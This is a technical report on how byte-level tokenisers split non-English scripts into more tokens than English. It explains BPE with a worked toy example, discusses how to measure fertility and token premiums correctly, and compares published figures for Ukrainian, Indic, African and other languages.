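# Under-tokenisation of non-English scripts in language models: how to measure it, what it costs and how to reduce it

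## How tokenisers split text, and where extra tokens come from

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. A language model processes these tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. Most tokenisers in use were trained on largely English text. They keep common English words whole but split words of Ukrainian, Amharic, Hindi and many other languages into several short pieces, so a Ukrainian sentence can take twice as many tokens as its English translation. This matters because providers of commercial models charge by the token, and any model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once.

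A tokeniser's vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can produce. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared models whose vocabularies mostly have 128,000 to 256,000 entries. Each entry has a number, the token ID, and the model receives only these numbers. For example, ID 15166 stands for the Cyrillic letter о in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*).

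Inside the model, the ID selects a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (often a thousand or more) that represents the token in all later computation. The output layer then scores every entry in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The embedding and output tables take up a large share of a small model. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) describes a table with 65,536 entries of 1,024 numbers each, or 67 million numbers, about an eighth of everything the model learns in training.

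Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, because training tunes each row of the embedding table to the piece of text its token ID stands for. Replacing the tokeniser afterwards changes the meaning of nearly every ID, so the rows no longer fit. Adding tokens means enlarging both the embedding table and the output layer. Didenko (2026), in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, describes both difficulties for Ukrainian. New rows also start untrained, and *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) explains that a row gets a training signal only when its token appears in the current batch of text. A tokeniser that favours English is therefore hard to correct once the model is trained.

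### Text as bytes

Most current tokenisers start from bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Computers store text as bytes under a standard called UTF-8, which nearly every web page uses. UTF-8 uses one byte for each basic Latin letter and more for each character in other scripts.

| Bytes per character | Scripts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latin letters without accents | a = 61 |
| 2 | Cyrillic, Greek, Arabic, Hebrew, N'Ko | ж = D0 B6 |
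| 3 | Devanagari (Hindi), Ethiopic (Amharic), Thai, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | न = E0 A4 A8 |
| 4 | many emoji | 😀 = F0 9F 98 80 |

A vocabulary that starts with all 256 bytes can encode any text in any script. But if it has no longer tokens for Hindi, every Hindi letter becomes three tokens, a condition that *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) calls the byte-fallback regime. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, call the number of bytes in a character its "encoding floor". The name can mislead, because the token count falls well below that number wherever the vocabulary has longer tokens.

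### Building a vocabulary from a toy corpus

In most tokenisers, those longer tokens come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words it had never seen by building them from known pieces. They started from characters, and GPT-2 later started from bytes. BPE needs a corpus of sample text and one setting, the number of merges. Each merge is a learned rule that joins two neighbouring tokens into a longer one. The vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

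Before any counting comes pre-tokenisation. It cuts the corpus into chunks, roughly at the spaces, and no merge may join material across a cut. Sennrich and colleagues had speed in mind: the program can work through a list of distinct words and their frequencies and need not reread the running text. The rule has a lasting side effect, though. Since no token can span two words, one token per word is the best result possible, and English already comes close to it. (Some recent tokenisers loosen the rule.)

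An invented corpus of 23 words shows how this works: "the" nine times, "then" four times, "that" three times, "also" five times, and the Ukrainian word "також", which means "also", twice. The example ignores spaces. Each English letter is one byte, while the Ukrainian word has five letters and ten bytes, D1 82 D0 B0 D0 BA D0 BE D0 B6. At the start every byte is a token, so the corpus is 95 tokens long, and the vocabulary holds the 256 possible bytes. Training stops when the vocabulary reaches 262 entries, after six merges.

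BPE counts every pair of adjacent symbols. The pair t, h occurs 16 times and h, e occurs 13 times, while each pair inside "також" occurs twice. BPE adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, th, replaces t, h with it throughout the corpus, and counts again. When pairs tie, BPE first merges the one that appears earliest in the text.

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New token | Corpus length in tokens |
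|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 16 | th | 79 |
| 2 | th + e | 13 | the | 66 |
| 3 | a + l | 5 | al | 61 |
| 4 | al + s | 5 | als | 56 |
| 5 | als + o | 5 | also | 51 |
| 6 | the + n | 4 | then | 47 |

The vocabulary is now full. Three of the four distinct English words are single tokens and "that" takes three (th, a, t), so the 21 English words take 27 tokens. The two copies of "також" still take ten tokens each, so they account for 2 of the corpus's 23 words and 20 of its 47 tokens.

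Each merge uses one vocabulary entry and shortens the corpus by one token for each place where the pair occurs. Joining t and h saved 16 tokens, while any merge inside "також" would have saved 2. BPE always picks the merge that saves the most tokens, regardless of language. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect at full scale, where limited vocabulary space goes to pieces that serve the best-represented languages before pieces that smaller languages need.

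Ukrainian words also need more merges to become single tokens. "Also" needed three, while "також" would need nine because it starts as ten bytes. This difference matters less in a large corpus, where the merge that builds the letter а out of D0 and B0 serves every word containing that letter. The mix of languages in the corpus matters more. If the toy corpus had contained six copies of "також", its pairs would have occurred six times each and overtaken those of "also". The last four merges would then all have gone to Ukrainian, leaving "також" at six tokens and "also" at four. Unless the vocabulary grows, each entry used for one language leaves one fewer for the others.

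The list of merges is fixed when training ends. To split new text, the tokeniser breaks it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "than", which is not in the toy corpus, is split into th, a and n.

The main alternative to BPE is the unigram tokeniser. It starts with a very large list of candidate pieces, gives each a probability, discards those that contribute least, and splits new text into the most probable sequence of pieces. Land and Pinter (2025), in *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?*, say the method has seen limited use outside the SentencePiece software package because it is complicated to implement. Like BPE, it depends on how often pieces occur, and Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, list poor treatment of smaller languages as a weakness of both methods.

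### One Ukrainian word in a real tokeniser

Real vocabularies have room for a hundred thousand merges or more, and real corpora contain some Ukrainian and a good deal of Russian, which shares most of its letters with Ukrainian. Current tokenisers therefore split Ukrainian words into pieces somewhere between single bytes and whole words. GPT-2 shows an early stage of this merging. Petrov and colleagues give the example of the Bulgarian word "защо" ("why"), which has four letters and eight bytes. GPT-2 splits it into six tokens, because а and о are single tokens while з and щ take two each, one per byte.

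A tokeniser can split "також" into as many as ten tokens, if no merge applies, or as few as one. It produces five if its vocabulary has the separate letters and nothing longer. According to Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, the tokeniser of Qwen 3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses three. Each merge that applies removes one token, so at least seven must have applied. "Також" is an everyday word that occurs 1,709 times in the 1.34-million-word Ukrainian corpus Dobrovolskyi used, where it takes up 5,127 tokens. If Qwen 3 had a single token for it, 3,418 of those would disappear.

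Tokens need not correspond to whole letters. Didenko found that the vocabulary of GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, includes a token made of a space and the byte D0, which is the first half of many Cyrillic letters. This token marks the start of a word that begins with one of those letters, and the next token determines which one. Another token joins the complete letter о to the first half of whatever letter follows. These units make no sense to a reader of Ukrainian, but they suit a procedure that counts bytes, because very many Cyrillic letters begin with D0 and it appears next to many other bytes.

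Longer words show how far tokenisers differ. Ovcharov tested the Ukrainian word "відповідальність" ("responsibility"), which has 16 letters and 32 bytes. The tokenisers of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 split it into four tokens that roughly match its meaningful parts, while Qwen 3's splits it into nine, six of them single letters. For whole texts, the usual measure is fertility, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. On the same sentences in both languages, Ovcharov measured a fertility of about 1.2 for English and between 2.2 and 3.6 for Ukrainian, depending on the tokeniser.

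### Names for the problem, and how it came to notice

Authors have not agreed on what to call this. "Under-tokenisation" and "over-tokenisation" both mean that a language has too few entries in the vocabulary and therefore too many tokens in its text. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), for example, uses the term "under-tokenized languages". "Over-segmentation" is also common, Alqahtani and colleagues use "over-fragmentation", and Sennrich and colleagues used "oversplitting" in 2015. Other names describe the consequences, such as Ovcharov's "tokenizer tax", Foroutan and colleagues' "tokenization tax", Kim and Jung's "token-budget disparity" and Dobrovolskyi's "overhead". From here on, this report uses "fragmentation" to mean cutting a language's words into many short tokens.

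Sennrich and colleagues knew that splitting words into too many tokens slows a system down, but they were building translation systems for one pair of languages at a time. Comparisons of many languages under a single tokeniser came later. Rust and colleagues (2021) used fertility, the average number of tokens per word, to help assess how well a multilingual model serves each of its languages. In 2023, when ChatGPT was newly popular and companies charged for access to their models by the token, two groups independently ran the same text in many languages through the same tokenisers and compared the token counts. One was Petrov and colleagues, and the other was Ahia and colleagues, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*

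## Measuring fertility so that languages can be compared

To measure how much more finely a tokeniser splits Ukrainian than English, one chooses a text in each language, counts the words and tokens, adds up the counts and compares them. Some seemingly minor choices in these steps change the result by a third, and one popular way of interpreting the result is wrong.

A text's length can be counted in tokens (N), words (W), characters (C) or bytes (B). Only N depends on the tokeniser. Nearly every measure in the literature is a ratio of these counts. In the table, L is the language under study and "en" is English.

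| Measure | Formula | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility, F | N / W | comparing tokenisers on one text |
| Fertility ratio | F(L) / F(en) | a rough comparison of languages |
| Corpus token count | N for a whole corpus | comparing tokenisers on any text, or languages on a parallel corpus |
| Token premium | N(L) / N(en), on the same content | the relative cost of saying the same thing |
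| Characters per token | C / N | comparing tokenisers on a language without spaces |
| Bytes per token | B / N | seeing how far a tokeniser gets beyond single bytes |

The names vary from paper to paper. *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (Sharma, 2026) calls the token premium "parity". *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025) divides a language's average tokens per sentence by the English average and calls the result "relative tokenization cost". This is also the token premium, because both averages are over the same number of sentences, which cancels. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), a study of 20 African languages, confusingly uses "premium" to mean the fertility ratio.

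### Choosing a text

Measuring a token premium requires the same content in both languages, so studies use a parallel corpus, a collection of the same sentences translated into many languages. The usual choice is FLORES-200, which has about 2,000 sentences that professionals translated from English into some 200 languages. Many studies use only the devtest part, which has 1,012 sentences. SIB-200, which Ovcharov used for European languages, consists of about 1,000 FLORES sentences with topic labels added.

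FLORES and SIB-200 share their sentences, so agreement between them is weak evidence that fertility ratios do not depend on the corpus. Somide found a correlation of 0.9998 between the ratios on the two and took this as proof that they do not. The same paper has a better check on a separate collection of translated news, where the correlation over 12 languages was still 0.998. Individual ratios changed more than this correlation suggests. For example, the ratio for Yoruba under OpenAI's o200k tokeniser rose from 1.85 to 2.05.

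A corpus can also be too small. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) measured each language's byte premium, the number of bytes it needs relative to English for the same content. Results from FLORES, the Bible and a large collection of translated web sentences correlated above 0.90. Results from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is about twenty lines long, correlated less strongly.

Translated text tends to run longer than text written directly in the same language. The FLORES texts were written in English and translated into the other languages, so the premium over English comes out somewhat too high for every language. Sharma works out the direction of this bias for each corpus but does not measure its size. Comparing two translated languages, such as Ukrainian and Polish, avoids this bias because both texts are translations from English.

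The alternative is to use texts originally written in each language, which provides a large amount of natural text without translation. Dobrovolskyi compared BrUK, a genre-balanced Ukrainian corpus of 805 texts, with the Brown corpus, 1.23 million words of English in matching genres. But the two corpora differ in content, so dividing the Ukrainian token total by the English one would mostly compare their sizes. Only tokens per word can be meaningfully compared here, and a token premium can't be calculated from BrUK and Brown alone.

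### Counting words

The simplest way to count words is to split at spaces, as Ovcharov did. Somide used the Unicode standard's word-boundary rules (UAX-29), which depend on the type of each character. The two methods give different counts for ordinary Ukrainian. Splitting at spaces counts "по-перше" ("firstly") as one word, while the Unicode rules count two. Ukrainian also often uses a dash with a space on either side where English has "is", and splitting at spaces counts that dash as a word. A cruder pattern, which Somide keeps as a fallback, treats any unbroken run of letters and digits as a word, so it cuts "п'ять" ("five") in two at the apostrophe.

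These differences are small in Ukrainian and matter mainly when someone compares figures from two papers. Other languages pose a more basic problem. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) do not use fertility because, they argue, linguists have no accepted definition of a word that holds across languages. Chinese does not put spaces between words, and English "ice cream" contains a space but otherwise behaves as one word. Even with an agreed definition, languages would put different amounts of meaning into each word. For example, Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

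Tokens per space-separated word has no meaning in Chinese, Japanese, Thai or Burmese. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which examines how a model's internal representation of its assistant role changes with the language, covers all four. It therefore reports tokens per character for all 30 of its languages, after checking that the per-word measure gave the same result in the other 26. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, count characters for Chinese and words for the other 29 languages, and warn that the Chinese figure is not comparable.

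Switching to characters or bytes does not solve the problem, because languages also differ in how much they express per character and per byte. A tokeniser that uses raw bytes as its tokens has exactly one byte per token in every language, but Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 3.94 times as many bytes, and therefore tokens, as English for the same content. Sharma compared tokenisers in ordinary use on the same sentences and found that each used at least 1.77 times as many tokens for Sanskrit as for English. Yet Sanskrit in its own script reached as much as 7.21 bytes per token, against about 4.9 for English, which made it look more efficiently tokenised. Sanskrit letters take three bytes each, so a token holding seven bytes of Sanskrit holds only two or three letters.

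Fertility survives the objection in one use, which is comparing tokenisers on a single text. If tokeniser A produces N(A) tokens and tokeniser B produces N(B), both fertilities have the same W underneath, and it cancels:

F(A) / F(B) = N(A) / N(B)

The ratio between two tokenisers' fertilities on the same text doesn't depend on how the words are counted, provided the same count is used for both. For a set of Ukrainian news sentences, Ovcharov measured a fertility of 3.62 for Qwen 3 and 2.16 for Llama 4, so Qwen 3 needs 68% more tokens. The ranking of tokenisers is also stable across kinds of text. Ovcharov ran six tokenisers on Ukrainian news and Ukrainian Wikipedia and got the same ranking on both, though every fertility was higher on Wikipedia, which is full of names and technical terms.

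### Counting tokens

Text needs a consistent Unicode form before its tokens are counted. The Ukrainian letter й, for example, can be stored as one character (bytes D0 B9) or as и followed by a separate breve (D0 B8 CC 86), and the two look identical on screen. A tokeniser that has learned merges for the short form may break the long one into several tokens. Somide converts all text to the composed form, called NFC, before counting, as do Teklehaymanot and Nejdl. Somide suggests that the decomposed form could double the token count in scripts with many accents.

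Many tokenisers add special tokens to mark the beginning and end of a text. These are best left out of the count, because they add the same number of tokens to every sentence, which brings the ratio between languages closer to 1. If an English sentence takes 25 tokens and its Amharic translation takes 200, the premium is 8.0. With two markers on each, the counts become 27 and 202 and the premium drops to 7.5.

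For most open models, this means downloading the tokeniser and running it, which is free. Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenisers of Claude and Gemini, but they offer services that count the tokens in a text without showing where it is split. The count can include tokens that the service adds to every message, which badly inflates the fertility of a short text. Ovcharov, who took token counts from the usage figures of a commercial service, therefore joined the short SIB-200 texts into blocks of about 6,000 characters, or roughly 840 Ukrainian words, to make this overhead negligible. Where a tokeniser was also available to download, the service's count and the local one differed by 0.7 to 1.8%, which is small beside the other effects described here.

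Running a tokeniser locally has risks too. In Somide's first run, the file for Qwen 3 had not finished downloading, but the software loaded it without an error and returned zero tokens for every sentence in every language. The run's log listed the tokeniser as working. When Somide repeated the measurement with the full file, Qwen 3 turned out to be the best of the eleven tokenisers for N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa. This overturned part of the paper's advice.

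### Adding up

There are two ways to calculate a corpus's fertility, or tokens per word: average the ratios of its sentences, or divide its total tokens by its total words. If one sentence has 2 words and 8 tokens and another has 18 words and 36 tokens, the first method gives 3 (the mean of 4 and 2) and the second gives 2.2 (44 tokens over 20 words). Dividing the totals weights each sentence by its length and matches what a user would pay for the whole text, whereas averaging the ratios gives a two-word headline as much weight as a paragraph. Sharma and Somide both divide the totals. Ovcharov averages ratios, but over blocks of nearly equal length, for which the two methods give almost the same result.

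The bootstrap is the usual way to calculate a margin of error. The program draws 1,012 sentences at random from the 1,012 in the corpus, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the figure, repeats this a thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For a premium, it has to draw each sentence together with its translation so that both sides have the same content. The ranges on FLORES are narrow, with Somide's typically within 0.05 of the fertility ratio for languages in Latin script.

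These ranges may be a little too narrow. FLORES takes consecutive sentences from the same documents, and neighbouring sentences share names and vocabulary, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand unrelated sentences. Sharma therefore ran a second bootstrap that drew blocks of 50 consecutive sentences. In one comparison of Sanskrit with English, on transcripts of radio broadcasts, the premium was 1.025. The range was 1.013 to 1.037 when drawing single sentences and 0.999 to 1.050 when drawing blocks, so only the second includes 1, the value for equal token counts.

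### Why a fertility ratio is not a price ratio

Averaging six tokenisers on SIB-200, Ovcharov found a fertility of 2.66 for Ukrainian and 1.23 for English. Dividing gives 2.16, and Ovcharov concludes that the same content costs 2.2 times as much to process in Ukrainian. That does not follow, because the Ukrainian translation and the English original do not have the same number of words. Since N = F × W, the token premium is

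N(uk) / N(en) = [F(uk) / F(en)] × [W(uk) / W(en)]

The premium is the fertility ratio multiplied by the ratio of word counts. Ukrainian has no articles and usually leaves out "is" and "are", so a Ukrainian translation tends to have fewer words than its English source. If we assume 85 Ukrainian words for every 100 English ones, the Ukrainian takes 85 × 2.66 = 226 tokens and the English 100 × 1.23 = 123. The premium is then 1.84, an extra cost of 84% rather than the 116% in Ovcharov's reading. Because SIB-200 is a parallel corpus, dividing the two token totals would have given the premium directly, without an assumed word count.

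In the 1,012 FLORES sentences, Sharma counts 21,901 words in English, 16,975 in Sanskrit and 25,643 in Hindi. Sanskrit has about 78 words for every 100 in English because it fuses neighbouring words and builds long compounds, while Hindi has 117. In Sharma's most favourable case, Sanskrit took 1.77 times as many tokens as English, but the fertility ratio was about 2.3, which overstates the premium. For Hindi, the fertility ratio understates the premium by 15%.

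The mistake can reverse a conclusion. Before measuring, Sharma predicted that Sanskrit would take more than 1.5 times as many tokens as Hindi. It took between 1.06 and 1.35 times as many with the four general-purpose tokenisers, so the prediction failed. The fertility ratio was at least 1.60 for all four, so using it would have wrongly confirmed the prediction.

The formula can also show whether a paper's figures are consistent. For GPT-2, Sharma reports a Sanskrit premium of 7.86 over English. With the word counts above, the fertility ratio should then be about 10.1, but the paper gives 8.38. One of these numbers must be wrong or based on a different word count. The measured premiums do not depend on word counts, so this discrepancy does not affect the main finding.

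Somide makes the same mistake as Ovcharov and relies on it more heavily. The paper interprets the fertility ratio as the number of tokens a speaker needs relative to an English speaker "for the same meaning". Its cost estimates multiply each language's fertility by 1,000 words, which assumes that every translation has as many words as the English. Somide grants that translations vary in length but argues that a parallel corpus accounts for this. It would if the calculation used token totals, but dividing each total by that language's own word count removes the information about length.

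This matters less when the ratio is large. Somide reports a ratio of 7.36 for Amharic under o200k. If Amharic used as few words as Sanskrit, it would still need 5.7 times as many tokens as English. The same correction would reduce Hausa's ratio from 1.35 to 1.05, though Hausa may well need no correction, or one in the other direction. The ratio is most likely to be distorted for languages that pack a whole clause into one written word. Somide names Zulu, Xhosa and Kinyarwanda among them and notes that this inflates their fertility, but does not correct the ratios or the costs.

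Dobrovolskyi makes a milder version of this error. The paper measured the Ukrainian product descriptions that an online shop's assistant would send to a model, which came to 1,450 tokens per query under o200k. It had no English translation, so it divided by the fertility ratio of 1.90 to estimate an English length of 764 tokens. This assumes that both versions have the same number of words. If Ukrainian needed only 85 words for every 100 in English, the English version would be about 900 tokens long, and the Ukrainian overhead would be 61% instead of 90%.

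### How much the protocol moves the result

Dobrovolskyi also shows that the fertility ratio is sensitive to how text is fed to the tokeniser. One experiment tokenised the whole of BrUK and Brown as running text, while another tokenised 5,000 words from each language one at a time.

| Tokeniser | Ukrainian, running text | English, running text | Ratio | Ukrainian, word by word | English, word by word | Ratio |
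|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o200k (OpenAI) | 1.96 | 1.03 | 1.90 | 2.78 | 1.26 | 2.22 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 1.75 | 1.04 | 1.68 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Grok (xAI) | 2.27 | 1.03 | 2.21 | 2.81 | 1.07 | 2.61 |

A likely reason is that a word in running text normally follows a space, and these tokenisers store most common words together with the space in front. A word on its own lacks that space, so the tokeniser uses less common pieces. The effect is larger for Ukrainian, presumably because it has fewer whole-word tokens to begin with. Encoding words one at a time raises every ratio by 17 to 19% but doesn't change the ranking of the three tokenisers. For o200k, the bootstrap range around the word-by-word figure is 2.18 to 2.26, well above the running-text figure of 1.90. The bootstrap measures only how much the result depends on which words were sampled, so it can't show whether encoding isolated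 words was sensible. People send models running text, so 1.90 is the more relevant number.

Published figures for the same tokeniser on the same language can differ even more. For Qwen 3 on Ukrainian, they range from 2.82 to 3.97 tokens per word.

| Source | Text | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Dobrovolskyi | BrUK, balanced genres | 2.82 |
| Ovcharov | SIB-200 | 3.62 |
| Ovcharov | legal documents, counted through an API | 3.90 |
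| Ovcharov | Wikipedia | 3.97 |

Some of the spread comes from the kind of text. The two papers' results differ by a similar proportion for every tokeniser they share. Fertility is higher on SIB-200 than on BrUK by 28% for Qwen 3, 25% for o200k and 23% for Llama 4. Because the gap is similar for all three, it must come from the texts or the way words are counted, rather than the tokenisers.

Fertility figures for English suggest that studies count words differently. Dobrovolskyi finds about 1.03 tokens per English word, Ovcharov 1.23, and Hakimov and colleagues about 1.4 on Wikipedia articles. A value of 1.03 is hard to reach if punctuation marks are not counted as words, because a comma or full stop is normally a separate token. Ordinary English has a punctuation mark every eight or ten words, which raises fertility to about 1.1 even if every word is a single token. The Brown corpus separates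 punctuation marks from words, so Dobrovolskyi's word count may well include them.

If so, the effect largely cancels when both languages go through the same procedure. Dividing Ovcharov's Ukrainian figures by the average English one gives a ratio of 1.99 for o200k and 1.75 for Llama 4, against 1.90 and 1.68 in Dobrovolskyi. The fertilities in the two papers differ by about a quarter, but the ratios differ by only about 5%. Combining a Ukrainian figure from one paper with an English figure from the other would give a ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 for o200k.

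### Checking a published figure

- **Which measure is it?** Fertility, a fertility ratio and a token premium are different quantities, and the word "premium" in a paper does not settle which one it means. Only a ratio of token totals on the same content gives relative cost.
- **What was the text?** For a premium it must be a parallel corpus. If English was the original, expect the figure to be slightly high.
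- **How did the authors count words?** An English fertility far from 1.2 on ordinary prose suggests an unusual method, and such figures do not mix with those from other papers.
- **Did the tokeniser see running text?** Isolated words give higher fertilities and higher ratios.
- **Which version of the tokeniser?** On the same Ukrainian corpus Dobrovolskyi measured 2.82 tokens per word for Qwen 3 and 2.01 for Qwen 3.5.
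- **Did the authors remove special tokens and message overhead, and add up before dividing?** Both matter most when the texts are single sentences.
- **Do the numbers fit together?** Where a paper gives word counts, the fertility ratio times the ratio of word counts should equal the premium.

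## How many more tokens each script takes in current tokenisers

In 2023 Petrov and colleagues ran the FLORES-200 sentences through 17 tokenisers and found that a text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Tokenisers trained for many languages also had large gaps. Even in models that process single characters or raw bytes, token counts differed more than fourfold for some pairs of languages.

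Three years later the worst cases are about as bad, but the typical case is much better. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found that Khmer takes 14.3 times as many tokens as English on Tekken, Mistral's tokeniser. Hindi took 4.8 times as many tokens as English on cl100k, the tokeniser OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. On o200k, which replaced it with GPT-4o in 2024, Hindi takes 1.6 times as many (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*).

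### The gap by script

Both of those studies measured token premiums on professionally translated text. Serval used 124 translations of the 1,997 English news sentences in NTREX-128. Arimbur and colleagues used all 25 pairs of Indian language and script in FLORES-200. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) covered 31 languages using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a much shorter text that gives rougher figures. For Ukrainian and the African languages, the best figures are the fertility ratios of Dobrovolskyi and Somide.

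In the table, English is 1 for every tokeniser, and the last figure in each row is the lowest the study found on any general or regional tokeniser. Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B are models from the Indian company Sarvam AI.

| Script | Language | cl100k | o200k | Lowest in the study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | German | 1.67 | 1.28 | 1.28 (o200k) | Câmara |
| Latin | Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
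| Latin | Hausa (fertility ratio) | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.35 (o200k) | Somide |
| Cyrillic | Russian | 2.61 | 1.37 | 1.37 (o200k) | Câmara |
| Cyrillic | Ukrainian (fertility ratio) | 3.20 | 1.90 | 1.68 (Llama 4) | Dobrovolskyi |
| Arabic | Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 1.53 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Chinese | Chinese, simplified | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.84 (DeepSeek V3) | Câmara |
| Japanese | Japanese | 2.58 | 1.91 | 1.45 (DeepSeek V3) | Câmara |
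| Hangul | Korean | 2.43 | 1.36 | 1.36 (o200k) | Câmara |
| Devanagari | Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 (Sarvam-1) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Tamil | Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.16 (Sarvam-1) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Odia | Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 (Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Ol Chiki | Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 (Sarvam-30B) | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Ethiopic | Amharic (fertility ratio) | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 (Gemma 4) | Somide |
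| N'Ko | N'Ko (fertility ratio) | 8.82 | 8.92 | 5.96 (Qwen 3) | Somide |

There is enough data for Amharic to convert its fertility ratio into a token premium. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), a paper on adapting models to Nepali, gives Amharic a premium of 7.59 on Llama 3's tokeniser. For the same FLORES sentences, Somide gives a fertility ratio of 9.67 on Llama 3.1, which has the same vocabulary. Dividing the premium by the ratio shows that the Amharic translation has about 78 words for every 100 in English. The fertility ratio of 7.36 on o200k therefore corresponds to a premium of about 5.8, and the premium on Gemma 4 is about 1.9. Câmara measured a higher premium of 6.76 on o200k, but used the Universal Declaration, which is a small sample of legal prose.

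Languages that share a script can have very different premiums on the same tokeniser. On o200k, Arimbur and colleagues measured premiums of 1.72 for Bengali, 2.00 for Assamese and 3.07 for Meitei, all in the Bengali script. In Devanagari, the premium ranges from 1.57 for Hindi to 2.20 for Kashmiri. Languages written in Latin script can also have high premiums. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, takes more tokens than Hindi on o200k, and its premium is close to 2 on every tokeniser in the study. Serval found a premium of 2.08 for Tahitian on o200k. Chinese takes fewer tokens than French on six of the seven tokenisers Serval tested, and 5% fewer than English on DeepSeek's. Across all 124 translations, the median premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokeniser.

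The figures for Yoruba, which is written in Latin letters with accents for tone, are the least certain. On o200k, Somide found fertility ratios of 1.85 and 2.05 on two corpora, and Câmara found a premium of 3.14. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), which used 120 items of teaching material on Python, found that Yoruba had the highest ratio on o200k of any language it tested, above Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Arabic. Texts vary in how fully they mark tone, which might explain some of the differences.

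Câmara's Vietnamese figures of 4.45 on cl100k and 3.56 on o200k are probably artefacts, compared with 1.47 on Qwen 2.5. Qwen's tokeniser converts text to the composed Unicode form before splitting it, and o200k does not. The source file most likely stores Vietnamese accents as separate characters, in which case only the Qwen figure reflects ordinary Vietnamese text.

### Cyrillic and Greek

For Ukrainian, Dobrovolskyi measured from 1.75 tokens per word on Llama 4 to 3.33 on cl100k. Ovcharov's averages over six tokenisers on SIB-200 are 1.23 tokens per word for English, 2.25 for Polish, 2.28 for Czech, 2.33 for Bulgarian, 2.66 for Ukrainian and 3.09 for Greek. Bulgarian uses Cyrillic and Polish uses Latin letters, yet their averages are within 4% of each other. Ukrainian also uses Cyrillic but takes 14% more tokens per word than Bulgarian, so the alphabet can't be the whole reason for its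 higher count.

Greek's average is high in large part because Qwen 3 takes 5.73 tokens per Greek word. The other five tokenisers average 2.56, only slightly more than the 2.47 they average on Ukrainian.

Câmara's premiums are the most useful evidence for Russian, since Ovcharov tested models on Russian text but published no Russian fertility. They are 2.61 on cl100k, 1.74 on Qwen 2.5, 1.54 on DeepSeek V3 and 1.37 on o200k. If Ukrainian translations have 85 words for every 100 in English, as assumed earlier, Dobrovolskyi's ratio of 1.90 on o200k becomes a premium of about 1.6. Russian would then take fewer tokens than Ukrainian, as one would expect given how much more Russian text there is online. None of these studies measured both languages on the same text, so the size of that gap is a guess.

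*TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) gives far higher figures for Russian. On Wikipedia articles, Russian takes 4.4 times as many tokens per character as English on Gemma 2 and 14.9 times as many on GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is impossible. A Cyrillic letter has two bytes, so it takes at most two tokens. Chiu's English text averages between four and just over five characters per token, so the ratio can't go much above 10. The error may have arisen because the Russian sample was longer than the English one and the calculation did not correct for it. The whole column of Russian figures is best ignored.

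There is little evidence on Kazakh and Serbian. Dobrovolskyi compared Cyrillic with Latin spelling for both, using lists of 1.17 million Kazakh and 2.05 million Serbian word forms. On o200k, each language takes fewer tokens in the script that dominates online, which is Cyrillic for Kazakh and Latin for Serbian. This comparison doesn't measure how many more tokens either language takes than English. Serval's translations include Serbian in both scripts, but the main table of premiums omits it.

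Tokenisers rank in nearly the same order on Ukrainian legal text as Ovcharov found on Ukrainian news and Wikipedia. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured seven models on 100 court decisions and found a range from 2.43 tokens per word for Llama 4 to 3.90 for Qwen 3. The paper on European languages reuses these figures and reports rank correlations above 0.97 across the three kinds of text, but it gives 2.850 tokens per word for Amazon's Nova Pro, where the legal paper gives 3.605.

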